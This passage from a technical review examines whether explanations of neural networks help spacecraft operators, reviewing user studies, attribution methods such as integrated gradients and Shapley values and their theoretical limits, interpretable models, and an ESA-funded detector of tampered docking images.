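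Even within one control room, people need different amounts of detail. Kotowski and colleagues built a tool that explains why a model has flagged satellite telemetry as abnormal. It gives spacecraft operations managers, who must decide quickly, a short account of the anomaly and its cause. Operations engineers can see which measurements mattered most and how a normal signal would have looked, and AI engineers can use the tool to investigate false alarms. Operations engineers reviewed the results, but the team didn't measure whether the explanations improved the engineers' decisions. The team also lists over-reliance among the security risks for space AI.

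### Explanations can raise trust without improving judgement

People over-rely on a system when they accept its wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject its correct advice. An explanation supports justified trust only if it helps people tell correct advice from wrong.

Explanations can raise the share of faults that operators diagnose correctly without helping them tell good advice from bad. Suppose an assistant diagnoses 90% of faults correctly, and an operator who rejects its advice is right half the time. If the operator accepts 80% of the advice without being able to tell good from bad, they diagnose $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 82\%$ of faults correctly. If persuasive explanations raise acceptance to 95%, the figure becomes 88%, but the operator now accepts 95% of the wrong diagnoses instead of 80%. On a spacecraft, one accepted wrong diagnosis could do more harm than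 all the extra correct ones prevent.

Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust, but this doesn't show that the trust was deserved.

Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, asked 30 people to diagnose simulated spacecraft anomalies with help from an AI agent. They assigned each person an agent of high, medium or low accuracy for two sessions, one with explanations and one without. With explanations, people diagnosed anomalies better and reported more trust in the agent. The agent's accuracy affected their performance but had no significant effect on their trust, which is worrying because people should trust a less accurate agent less. However, the experiment could have missed a real difference, because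 only about ten people used each level of agent and none of them could compare theirs with a better or worse one.

Larger studies in other fields give similar reasons for doubt. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled experiments from 27 articles in which people chose from a fixed set of options. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people given no help, but the explanations added little to the benefit of the advice alone. Studies at higher risk of bias also tended to report larger gains.

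The harm from bad explanations can outweigh the benefit of good ones. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial with 111 medical students, reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*. Misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. The students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

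Asking for explanations also doesn't show that a person can use them well. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. In the survey, 88% agreed that it was important for AI to explain its diagnoses, yet half trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. Some might have trusted those diagnoses without explanations, so the result doesn't show that the explanations caused that trust. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which, when predictions were wrong, people did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. If spacecraft operators are similar, engineers who choose an explanation because operators prefer it may choose badly.

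### When explanations help

Expertise seems to greatly affect how people use a model's advice. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) describes a 2026 experiment on diagnosing skin disease. Non-experts became more accurate mainly because they deferred to a good model, and they trusted its written explanations whether these were right or wrong. Clinicians caught the model's mistakes and did best when they saw only its prediction. Orson Xu, who led the study, says clinicians check the model against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts may use the explanation to form their opinion.

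Spacecraft operators resemble the clinicians when a fault is familiar, but they may be closer to the non-experts when a failure is new, which is when they would most want help. People also deferred more when they saw the explanation before trying their own diagnosis, so a control room could ask engineers to record a first guess before the system shows its answer.

Some experiments do find that explanations improve people's judgement. *Knowing (not) to know* describes two in which experts made predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Experts who had seen how the AI reasoned became better at judging their own ability, so they delegated more often and more effectively. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that cited specific evidence from a question increased appropriate switching between a person's answer and the AI's by 12%. If an explanation cited a specific temperature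 reading, an operator could check it against the telemetry.

The timing of explanations also matters. The experiments in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gave people supporting explanations only when their trust was low, which reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31% and made their final decisions more accurate. In one task, showing explanations all the time made under-reliance worse among people with low trust, perhaps because they saw more misleading explanations. Well-timed explanations could therefore help operators, who often start out sceptical, provided that the system deserves more trust than they give it.

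Explanations may also help most with difficult faults. A follow-up experiment, *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), compared two kinds of explanation from Daphne, an assistant for spacecraft anomalies. The basic kind described likelihoods in words, while the advanced kind gave numbers and detailed justifications. People did worse when the diagnosis was uncertain, but the advanced explanations were particularly helpful in those cases. The numbers and justifications were not tested separately, so the gain could have come from the numbers alone.

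### Experiments with spacecraft crews

No controlled experiment appears to have tested whether explanations help working spacecraft operators decide when to rely on a learned system. The closest work studied the virtual assistant Daphne in the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA), a NASA habitat where crews live for 45 days as if on a mission. *Evaluation of Trust in a Virtual Assistant Utilized for Enhancing Crew Autonomy* (Josan, 2024) compared 16 astronaut-like participants there with 12 university students in a laboratory, but did not compare sessions with and without explanations. On a standard trust questionnaire, the students averaged 30.7 and the HERA participants 26.0 when working alone. The difference of 4.7 has a standard error of about 4.1, so it may well be due to chance.

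Results from students may not carry over to professionals. San Saba News reported that, unlike the laboratory participants, the HERA participants did not resolve anomalies significantly faster or slower with Daphne. The HERA group included NASA engineers and pilots, and Daniel Selva, one of the researchers, attributed part of the difference to their training and experience.

Even a good experiment with operators would cover only some of the decisions that missions want to automate. In all these experiments, a person can read the advice before anyone acts on it, as in fault diagnosis on the ground. An attitude controller, however, issues commands continuously and too fast for anyone to accept or reject each one. People decide whether to rely on it mainly at mission acceptance. An explanation could help engineers at that point only if it accurately described what the network does, no matter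 how convincing an operator found it.

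## Why attribution is hard, shown on a planetary rover's image network

Attribution methods are meant to describe accurately what a network does. In *Explainability Tools Enabling Deep Learning in Future In-Situ Real-Time Planetary Explorations* (2022), Lundstrom, Mevada and colleagues at JPL and two Californian universities applied a widely used attribution method, integrated gradients, to a network that labels photographs from a Mars rover. They hoped to make such networks small enough for a spacecraft's computer and easier to verify.

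### The Mars image network

The network classified pictures as showing close-up rock, a distant landscape, a drill hole, part of the rover or the Sun. The team used AlexNet, an image-recognition design from the early 2010s with 58 million weights, and trained it on 1,132 pictures. It correctly labelled 91.6% of those and 84.2% of 153 test pictures not used in training. With so few test pictures, the test accuracy could be off by almost six percentage points either way.

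Attribution methods usually divide a network's output among the pixels of the image, but Lundstrom and colleagues divided it among neurons, the units inside the network. They cut the network in two at a layer near the end and treated that layer's activity as the input to the remaining part. For each picture, they calculated how much each neuron raised or lowered the network's confidence in each of the five labels. One neuron, for example, raised the confidence in "distant landscape" for pictures of landscapes but slightly lowered the confidence in "Sun" for pictures of the Sun.

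To rank the neurons, the team attributed the network's loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is its confidence in the correct label. If $p$ is about 50%, a neuron that adds 0.2 percentage points of confidence reduces the loss by about 0.004. If $p$ is about 95%, the same contribution reduces it by only about 0.002. A neuron therefore ranks higher if it adds confidence on difficult pictures, where $p$ is low.

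The team checked the ranking by switching neurons off. In one layer, accuracy on the test pictures fell quickly when they switched off the highest-ranked neurons first, but stayed high for much longer when they started with the lowest-ranked. They also switched off the 400 neurons that most raised the network's confidence in "drill hole". The network then recognised none of the drill holes, but labelled the other four kinds of picture as well as before. This is good evidence that the attributions identified neurons that affect the network's decisions.

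The results for shrinking the network are less clear. The team switched off 95% of the neurons in three layers, which removed 93% of the network's weights. Accuracy fell to 56.7%, then recovered to 88.9% after they retrained the rest. These accuracies seem to be for the training pictures. The team also reports 95.3% on the test pictures for the smaller network, which is hard to reconcile with 84.2% for the full one. They compared their ranking with random removal only before retraining, so the recovery may be due more to the retraining than to the ranking.

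Lundstrom and colleagues conclude that the smaller network is easier to test and validate. But they did not check it against any requirements, and it still has 3.9 million weights, about three times as many as the largest learned controllers that Hobbs and colleagues describe. Engineers who know which neurons the network needs to recognise drill holes still would not know which pictures it will get wrong, and verification depends on that.

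### Integrated gradients

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. It fails when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason the output is 1.

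Their solution, integrated gradients, starts from a reference input $x'$, a neutral input against which to measure the attribution. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from $x'$ to the actual input $x$. The attribution to input $i$ of a network $F$ is

$$A_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha ,$$

where $\alpha$ goes from 0 at the reference input to 1 at the actual input. The attributions then have a property called completeness:

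$$\sum_i A_i = F(x) - F(x') .$$

The attributions add up exactly to the difference between the network's outputs for the actual input and the reference input. The method needs only 20 to 300 runs of the network. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture as the reference input.

They justified the method by listing properties that any attribution should have, such as giving zero attribution to an input that the network ignores and giving the same attributions to two networks that compute the same function. They claimed that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs equally. Researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom, who is also the first author of the Mars study, and Razaviyayn repaired the argument in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*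 (2023), using other lists of properties that do identify the method uniquely. These proofs support the method only for someone who accepts one of the lists.

### Shapley values

The main alternative comes from game theory, where the Shapley value is a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. Suppose the inputs join one at a time in a random order, and each gets credit for the change in the output when it arrives. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

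$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus i}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup i) - v(S)\big] .$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, $S$ is the group of inputs that have already joined, and $v(S)$ is the output with only that group present. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) explains that this is the only division that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, an input that contributes nothing gets nothing, an input's share doesn't depend on its label, and when two games are added together, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two games.

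A network can't run with some of its inputs missing, though, so someone has to decide what $v(S)$ means. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show that people have done this in many ways, with very different results, and argue that this makes the uniqueness of the Shapley value meaningless in practice. A picture of 10,000 pixels also has 10,000! possible orders, which is too many to compute, so software has to estimate the average from a sample.

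Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even on a trivial function. Suppose a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the reference value for both is zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one at every point on the straight line from the reference to the actual inputs. The Shapley method gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

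### One alarm with several attributions

Suppose a rover multiplies the current in a wheel motor, $x_1$, by the motor's temperature, $x_2$, to get an alarm score $f = x_1 x_2$. On both scales, 1 is a normal reading and 0 is the lowest the sensor can report. The readings are now $(2, 3)$, so the score is 6.

With $(0, 0)$ as the reference input, the line to the actual input passes through the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2$, and the gradient with respect to $x_2$ is $x_1$, so

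$$A_1 = 2\int_0^1 3\alpha\,d\alpha = 3, \qquad A_2 = 3\int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 3 .$$

Other reference inputs give other answers:

| Reference input | What it represents | Current | Temperature | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Both readings at their lowest | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | An ordinary day | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| (2, 0) | The same current in the coldest possible motor | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The values in each row add up to the change in the score. Shapley values give the same three rows if missing inputs are replaced with their values from the reference input, so switching to them doesn't help. A cruder method multiplies each input by its gradient and needs no reference input, but it gives 6 and 6, which add up to twice the score.

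The network alone can't show which row is right, because it determines the output at every point but not which point a person should compare with the present one. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a neutral input whose score is near zero, but $(0, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$ both score exactly zero and give opposite impressions of the current. The right choice depends on what someone wants to know. An operator who wonders why the alarm went off today should compare today's readings with an ordinary day's. An engineer designing a cooling system might keep the current fixed and ask only about heat.

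Anyone can read this alarm's formula, so opacity does not cause the ambiguity. A person who knows the formula does not need a unique attribution because they can work out the score for any readings. With a deep network, people often have only the attribution, so its ambiguity matters a great deal.

The choice of reference input causes practical trouble with images. Integrated gradients multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, so if the reference is a black picture, a black pixel always gets zero, however important it was. A drill hole is a dark spot on a rock, so with this reference the surrounding rock would tend to get the credit. The Mars study divided the output among neurons and used zero activity as the reference. A neuron that matters because it is inactive therefore also gets zero, and perhaps no photograph would make the whole layer inactive.

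*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls an all-zero reference input "often pathological". It also warns that the line can pass through inputs unlike any in the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients. One remedy is to average over many reference inputs taken from real data. *FRInGe* (2026) reviews several versions of this idea and proposes defining the reference by the network's predicted probabilities instead of by an input. These methods depend less on any single reference input, but someone must still choose which data to average over or which prediction to treat as neutral.

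Choosing a reference input is particularly hard for systems that move. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tests attribution methods on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations with a chaotic solution that circles two lobes. Integrated gradients gave all three variables little importance near the centre when the reference input was the average state. The study suggests using a daily average, a reference forecast or another simulated forecast instead, depending on the aim, and warns that an average may be a state that never occurs. A satellite in a circular orbit is an extreme case, because its average position is the centre of the Earth.

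### Correlated inputs

Spacecraft carry duplicate sensors, and many of their other measurements rise and fall together, which makes it harder to divide credit for a network's output among them. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) gives an example of a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that outputs the first and ignores the second. Suppose the inputs come from two switches that detect overheating. Each is on half the time, they agree 90% of the time, and both are now on. The output is 1, compared with an average of 0.5, so the credit to divide between the two switches is 0.5.

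The "interventional" (or "marginal") approach fills in a missing switch's typical values without looking at the other switch. It gives 0.5 to the first switch and nothing to the second, the backup. The "conditional" approach fills in the values one would expect given the switches already present. The second switch then predicts the output quite well, because it usually agrees with the first. If it joins first, it raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, and if it joins last, it adds nothing. Its average is 0.2, which leaves 0.3 for the first switch. An engineer who sees these numbers might think that the network uses the second switch, even though cutting its wire would not change the output.

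*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the choice between the conditional and interventional approaches a "catch-22". The conditional approach needs an extra model of how the inputs are related. The interventional approach runs the network on input combinations that may never occur, such as one thermometer reading hot while its neighbour on the same pipe reads cold.

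Defenders of Shapley values reply that every account of importance faces this problem. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that both approaches are useful, since interventional values describe the function the network computes, while conditional values can reveal hidden dependencies. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) notes that the two agree when inputs are uncorrelated, and discusses using causal knowledge to divide the credit when inputs are correlated. Spacecraft engineers are better placed than most to do this because they know, for example, that a heater warms a tank and not the reverse.

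Causal knowledge doesn't remove every difficulty. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every pair of inputs in order, not that the attributions add up. Suppose engineers train the same network twice, and one version relies on sensor A while an equally accurate version relies on its duplicate, sensor B. A ranking that is faithful to each version must change between them, and a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about one. Calling the sensors tied would make the ranking incomplete. If engineers retrain a network late in a mission's development, the list of important sensors may change for no physical reason.

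### Maps that survive random weights

A saliency map shows an attribution as a picture, with the important pixels highlighted. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew new maps at each stage. A map useful for finding faults in the network should change completely.

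Maps of plain gradients changed when the network was randomized. Guided backpropagation discards negative values as it traces gradients back through the layers, and its maps stayed the same even when the whole network was random. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. When the network had random weights, the signs of the attributions were scrambled, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the original photograph, because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which keeps the outline of the picture visible. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which such networks can only memorise. The integrated gradients maps still showed recognisable digits, and an analyst could easily have mistaken them for the explanation of a working network.

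*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of these tests depends on the task. If a picture contains only one object, a trained network and a random one may both seem to respond to it. When the study used pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object in the trained network and produced a visibly different map for the random network, so it passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that results also depend on how the weights are randomised. The tests therefore don't rank methods fairly, but they do show that a convincing saliency map is very weak evidence. Engineers would do better to change the network and measure what happens, as the Mars study did when it switched off neurons.

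### Small changes and conflicting methods

Maps can also change too easily. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, altered 512 photographs by at most 8 brightness levels per pixel, too little for a person to notice. The network's labels stayed the same and its confidence hardly changed. But even when the alterations were random, the 1,000 most important pixels before and after overlapped by less than 30% on average. Deliberate alterations changed the maps more, and in one photograph of a truck they moved the highlighted region to a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to fool, but its maps still changed.

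Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the fragility comes from the network, not the attribution methods. A gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at each of the two inputs, and the maps differ because that sensitivity changes over a tiny distance. For a small change $\delta$ in the input, the gradient changes by about $H\delta$, where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the output curves. A linear controller has $H = 0$, so its gradient is the same everywhere. Training can reduce the fragility. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) found clearer maps in networks that were more resistant to small input changes.

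This defence seems right, but it does little to help a mission. Camera noise could give two nearly identical pictures different attribution maps, and an operator could not tell whether the reason for the label had changed too. Some engineers have used this sensitivity to detect tampered images, treating unusual attributions as a warning.

People who use several attribution methods on the same prediction often get conflicting answers. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into this. The team then compared six methods on four datasets. For images, the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, had a correlation of 0.001, about what two random lists would give. Two other methods, which worked on larger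 patches of the image, had a correlation of 0.90. When the team asked people how they would settle disagreements, 86% of the answers were either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or an admission that they didn't know.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. At $(2, 3)$ the gradient of the alarm score is 3 for current and 2 for temperature, so a small rise in current would raise the score more than an equal rise in temperature. Integrated gradients, measured from an ordinary day, gives 2 for current and 3 for temperature, so temperature has contributed more to the alarm. Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that methods satisfying the usual axioms tend to give similar attributions, so two methods may agree because they share assumptions.

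*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree about them, and treats explanations as one of several signals, alongside debugging and verification. This training would spare operators some confusion, but methods that agree can still both be misleading.

### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; final version 2024) raises a more basic objection. People often use an attribution to predict what would happen if an input changed a little. For example, they take a positive attribution to mean that raising the input would raise the output. The theorems show that this inference can be no better than guessing if the attribution method is complete and linear.

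Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets what it would get on its own. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, are both complete and linear. The main theorem also needs three conditions:

- The input can vary continuously around its present value.
- The reference input, or some of the reference data, lies outside the small range that the user is asking about.
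- The possible networks are varied enough to include functions that behave in any given way within that range and consist of two straight pieces outside it.

Deep networks of reasonable size usually meet the last condition. An example with one input shows the idea of the proof. With only one input, completeness forces the attribution to be $f(x) - f(x')$. Suppose $x = 2$ and $x' = 0$. The function $f(x) = x/2$ rises from 0 to 1 and is still rising at $x = 2$. Another function rises from 0 to 2 at $x = 1$, then falls to 1 at $x = 2$ and is still falling there. Both get an attribution of 1, although raising the input would raise the first function's output and lower the second's. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such pairs exist for every attribution value and every pair of local behaviours. In the worst case, a user who looks only at the attribution is no more likely to report a behaviour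 when it is present than when it is absent.

The theorem covers the worst case among all possible networks, so attribution might work better on networks produced by training. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They checked how well attribution methods could show whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simple gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

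The theorem still allows some uses of attribution. The methods give the right answer for linear models, and the gradient is reliable for tiny changes. The success of the Mars study is also compatible with the theorem. Switching a neuron off sets it to zero, which was the reference value in that study, so the experiment tested roughly what its attributions measure. Those attributions would have been poor predictors of the effect of making a neuron slightly more active.

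Bilodeau and colleagues recommend choosing a precise question about the network and then running it many times to find the answer. Their example network has ten inputs, and its output never changes faster than its inputs. About 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of the cases in which a 5% change in an input moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. For the largest controllers that Hobbs and colleagues describe, these runs would take over four minutes on a 100 MHz space processor, but engineers can do them in seconds on the ground with a copy of the network. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together, so the approach suits a controller with a dozen inputs much better than a camera network with thousands of pixels.

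### Looking inside the network

Research from 2025 and 2026 has not produced an attribution method that avoids these problems, but much of it tries to make the assumptions explicit. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, for example, includes a checklist for reporting how an attribution was calculated, which would at least stop people from comparing numbers that measure different things.

Other researchers study internal mechanisms by trying to find out what particular neurons, or patterns of activity across many neurons, represent. They then change that activity to see whether the output changes as they expect. Much of the recent work concerns language models. In the Mars study, a simple example of the same approach, most of the top neurons were important for only one kind of picture. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) also ranked neurons by their role in one patch of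 an image. Removing the top 1% for a patch reduced the attribution inside that patch more than removing the top 1% for the whole image did. This supports the ranking, but the study used integrated gradients both to rank the neurons and to measure the effect, so the test was not fully independent of the method.

Work on mechanisms has an advantage over saliency maps because experiments can show that a claim about a neuron is wrong. But knowing what many neurons do is not yet enough to predict how the network will behave on a new input. Engineers have also tried to explain networks in space systems using compact encodings of their internal activity.

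### Attributing a controller's commands

All the methods so far explain one output for one input. But a controller gives thousands of commands, and each one changes the controller's next input. For example, a controller might read a spacecraft's turn rate $\omega$ from a sensor as $s$ and command a change of $u = -s/2$. The next rate is then $\omega + u$.

1. The spacecraft is at rest, but the sensor fails for a moment and reads 4. The controller commands $-2$.
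2. The spacecraft now really is turning, at a rate of $-2$. The sensor has recovered and reads this correctly, so the controller commands $+1$.

If an engineer asks for an attribution of the second command, all the credit goes to the current reading of $-2$. This is correct but useless, because the spacecraft was turning only as a result of the earlier fault. To find the fault, the engineer has to trace the command back through the motion of the spacecraft:

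$$u_2 = -\tfrac12\,\omega_2 = -\tfrac12\left(\omega_1 - \tfrac12 s_1\right) = \tfrac14 s_1 = 1 ,$$

since $\omega_1 = 0$. The whole command is now due to the faulty reading. This calculation used a model of how the spacecraft moves, so an error in that model would make the attribution wrong as well. The engineer also had to know that the true rate was zero, which the faulty sensor could not have told them. Over hundreds of steps, with flexing panels and sloshing fuel, both requirements become much harder to meet.

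Some causes of a command aren't inputs. In reinforcement learning, engineers might choose a reward such as $-(\theta^2 + \lambda u^2)$, which penalises the pointing error $\theta$ and the control effort $u$. If $\lambda$ is small, the reward penalises effort only lightly, and the trained policy will fire its thrusters readily. The best explanation for why it fired so soon may then be that someone set $\lambda$ too low. But the policy doesn't observe $\lambda$, so an attribution to its inputs can't include $\lambda$. To measure its effect, engineers would have to retrain the policy with a different value.

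The training simulator raises the same problem. Suppose its thrusters respond instantly, while the real ones take a tenth of a second. Because of this simulation-to-flight gap, a policy trained in the simulator may brake too late when it approaches another spacecraft. An attribution might correctly show that the policy responded to the distance and the closing speed, but not that the mistake came from the delay the simulator left out.

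A command is a choice among alternatives, so engineers can also attribute the difference between the policy's scores for two actions. The result depends on which alternative they pick, as well as on the reference input. For example, the closing speed may explain why the policy fired a thruster rather than none, while the spacecraft's attitude may explain why it fired that thruster rather than another.

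The reference input can be easier to choose for a controller than for an image network. If the controller's inputs are errors, zero means that the spacecraft is pointing where it should and is not turning, so zero is a sensible reference. During a long turn, though, a better reference might be the position that the spacecraft should have reached by then.

Most of these difficulties would arise with a standard controller too. The controller in the example is a single multiplication, and a one-step attribution still missed the sensor fault. But an engineer can work out on paper how that controller will respond to a false reading, whereas with a deep network they have to find out by experiment. They can replay a flight in a simulator, correct one reading at a time and see which correction prevents the bad command. If the simulator is accurate enough, this is probably more useful for investigating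 a failure than any saliency map.

### The case for interpretable models

If explanations of a network are so uncertain, a mission could use a model that needs none. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has long argued for such models in high-stakes decisions. An explanation that matched a network perfectly could replace the network, but any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and people may not know where.

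Interpretable models include short decision trees, lists of rules, and additive models of the form $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots$. An engineer can plot each term of an additive model over the whole range of its input. The model still has no unique attribution, because each input's contribution depends on the value it is compared with. But the engineer can read the effect of any change from the plots, so they don't need to guess it from an attribution.

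The usual objection to using a simpler model is that it may be less accurate. Krishna and colleagues note that complex models such as deep networks often achieve higher accuracy than simple ones, which is why people want explanations of them. How much accuracy a mission would lose depends heavily on the inputs. A controller that receives a dozen measurements, each with a physical meaning, may lose very little. For such a controller, engineers can train a decision tree to imitate a successful network and then fly the tree, but they would have to test it separately because it may behave differently from the network.

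The objection is much stronger for images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, and nobody has written a short rule that recognises a drill hole from pixel values. The Mars network is still far from readable after pruning removed 93% of its weights.

Interpretable models can also mislead people. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting mistakes. Remote Agent was readable but still deadlocked in flight. A decision tree trained in a simulator without thruster delays will brake too late, just as a network would, although an engineer who reads the tree's rules has a better chance of noticing the error.

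Missions can combine the two approaches. A network could estimate the sizes and positions of rocks from an image, and a readable rule could then choose the rover's path. Engineers could verify the rule in the usual way and measure the network's errors against rocks of known size. They would still have to rely on statistics to judge the network's estimates, but a person could check every step from those estimates to the chosen path.

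## Explanation methods built for docking cameras and reaction wheels

Some engineers keep a deep network and add software that watches its internal activity. A group at City, University of London uses attributions to detect tampered camera images during spacecraft docking. A group led from the University of Bologna labels each alarm from a network that monitors reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a spacecraft. Both groups created most of their test cases themselves, so they could count how often the software was right.

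### From a docking image to an alarm

Song and Aouf (2021), in *Trust Through Explainability Of AI Based Space Software*, described City's earlier work on explaining networks that help spacecraft dock and land. The European Space Agency (ESA) then funded a City project on tampering, which ran from 2022 to 2024. Wang, Aouf and colleagues (2025), in *Robust adversarial attacks detection for deep learning based relative pose estimation*, report the docking part, which works as follows:

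1. A camera on the approaching spacecraft takes a colour picture of 744 by 480 pixels.
2. An image network reduces the picture to 1,000 numbers, one for each unit of a layer near its end.
3. The output layers turn these into nine numbers, three for the target's relative position and six for its attitude.
4. An attribution method divides each of the nine outputs among the 1,000 units.
5. A second network takes the resulting 9,000 attributions and decides whether someone has tampered with the picture.

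The team trained the first network on rendered pictures of Jason-1, a NASA satellite. They made 32,500 pictures along 13 simulated approaches, from 60 metres away to 10 metres, and kept a fifth for testing. The network's average error on the test pictures was 0.49 metres in position and 0.68 degrees in attitude. The test pictures seem to have come from the same 13 approaches as the training pictures, so the network's errors might be larger on a new approach.

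To simulate tampering, the team used a standard technique that makes small changes across the whole picture, chosen to increase the network's error. A person would not notice the changes at the weaker settings. A simulated spacecraft steered by the network's estimates usually missed its target if strong enough tampering continued for long enough at close range, but the weakest tampering never made it miss.

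Wang and colleagues computed the attributions with a fast approximation of SHAP values, using 1,000 training pictures as the reference data. They divided the outputs among the 1,000 units because dividing them among the picture's 1,071,360 pixel values would have taken far too much computing. They think this could make the method fast enough for flight.

The second network is an LSTM, which takes its input as a sequence. In the published design, that sequence is the nine outputs for a single picture, so the detector processes each picture separately and can't detect a jump in estimated position between pictures. Quadir, in City's own account, *Robustly detecting sneaky cyberattacks that might throw AI spacecraft off course*, instead describes the LSTM as comparing successive images over time.

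### Detection rates

The other results come from ESA's summary of the project, *Explainable Secure Deep Learning Software for Spacecraft GNC Systems* (2024). GNC stands for guidance, navigation and control.

| Test of the LSTM detector | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated docking | 99.21% |
| Laboratory photographs, altered digitally | 96.29% |
| Laboratory photographs, with a pattern projected onto the target | 80% |
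| Simulated Mars landing, tampering until touchdown | 96.06% |
| Simulated Mars landing, tampering for a short period | 90.16% |

In the laboratory, a robot arm moved a camera towards a one-ninth scale model of Jason-1. The team had trained both networks only on rendered pictures of the model, so the camera's photographs tested whether the detector still worked with real light and camera noise. The team replaced the background of each photograph with black, which made the test easier than it would have been with the Earth behind the target.

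The detector was right about every photograph at the three strongest settings, but its accuracy fell to 90.44% at the weakest. Tampering that weak did no serious harm in simulated docking, but weak tampering changed the estimated position more in the photographs than in the rendered pictures. The team did not use the photographs to steer a spacecraft, so it did not test whether these larger changes would cause serious harm. The published averages are slightly lower than the simple averages of the results at each strength, which are 99.52% for simulated docking and 97.78% for the photographs.

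The projector test is the most realistic because the altered light passed through a real lens and camera. ESA suggests lighting conditions and the camera's image processing may explain the drop to 80%.

These figures combine correct decisions on altered and unaltered pictures, so they don't give the detector's false-alarm rate. In the simulated docking tests, tampering had a 20% chance of starting at any picture and then continued for five pictures, so more than half of all pictures were altered. In a real mission, tampering would be very rare. Each simulated approach had 2,500 pictures, so even a 0.5% false-alarm rate would produce about 12 false alarms in an approach with no tampering.

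In the landing tests, three learned policies flew the lander in turn as it descended, and without tampering they landed it softly in all 300 simulated runs. When tampering stopped partway down, the lander could end up somewhere unlike anything in its training, so the detector had to distinguish unfamiliar views from altered ones, and its accuracy fell to 90.16%. A second detector design, which ESA reports alongside the LSTM, reached 92.92%.

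### Why an alarm doesn't need a faithful reason

An attribution that explains a decision poorly can still be useful in an alarm. The alarm can work as long as a detector can learn to distinguish attributions for altered pictures from those for clean ones. The sensitivity to tiny changes that Ghorbani and colleagues found makes attribution maps unreliable as explanations, but it may help a detector. An alarm is also easier to check than an attribution, since the researchers know which pictures they altered.

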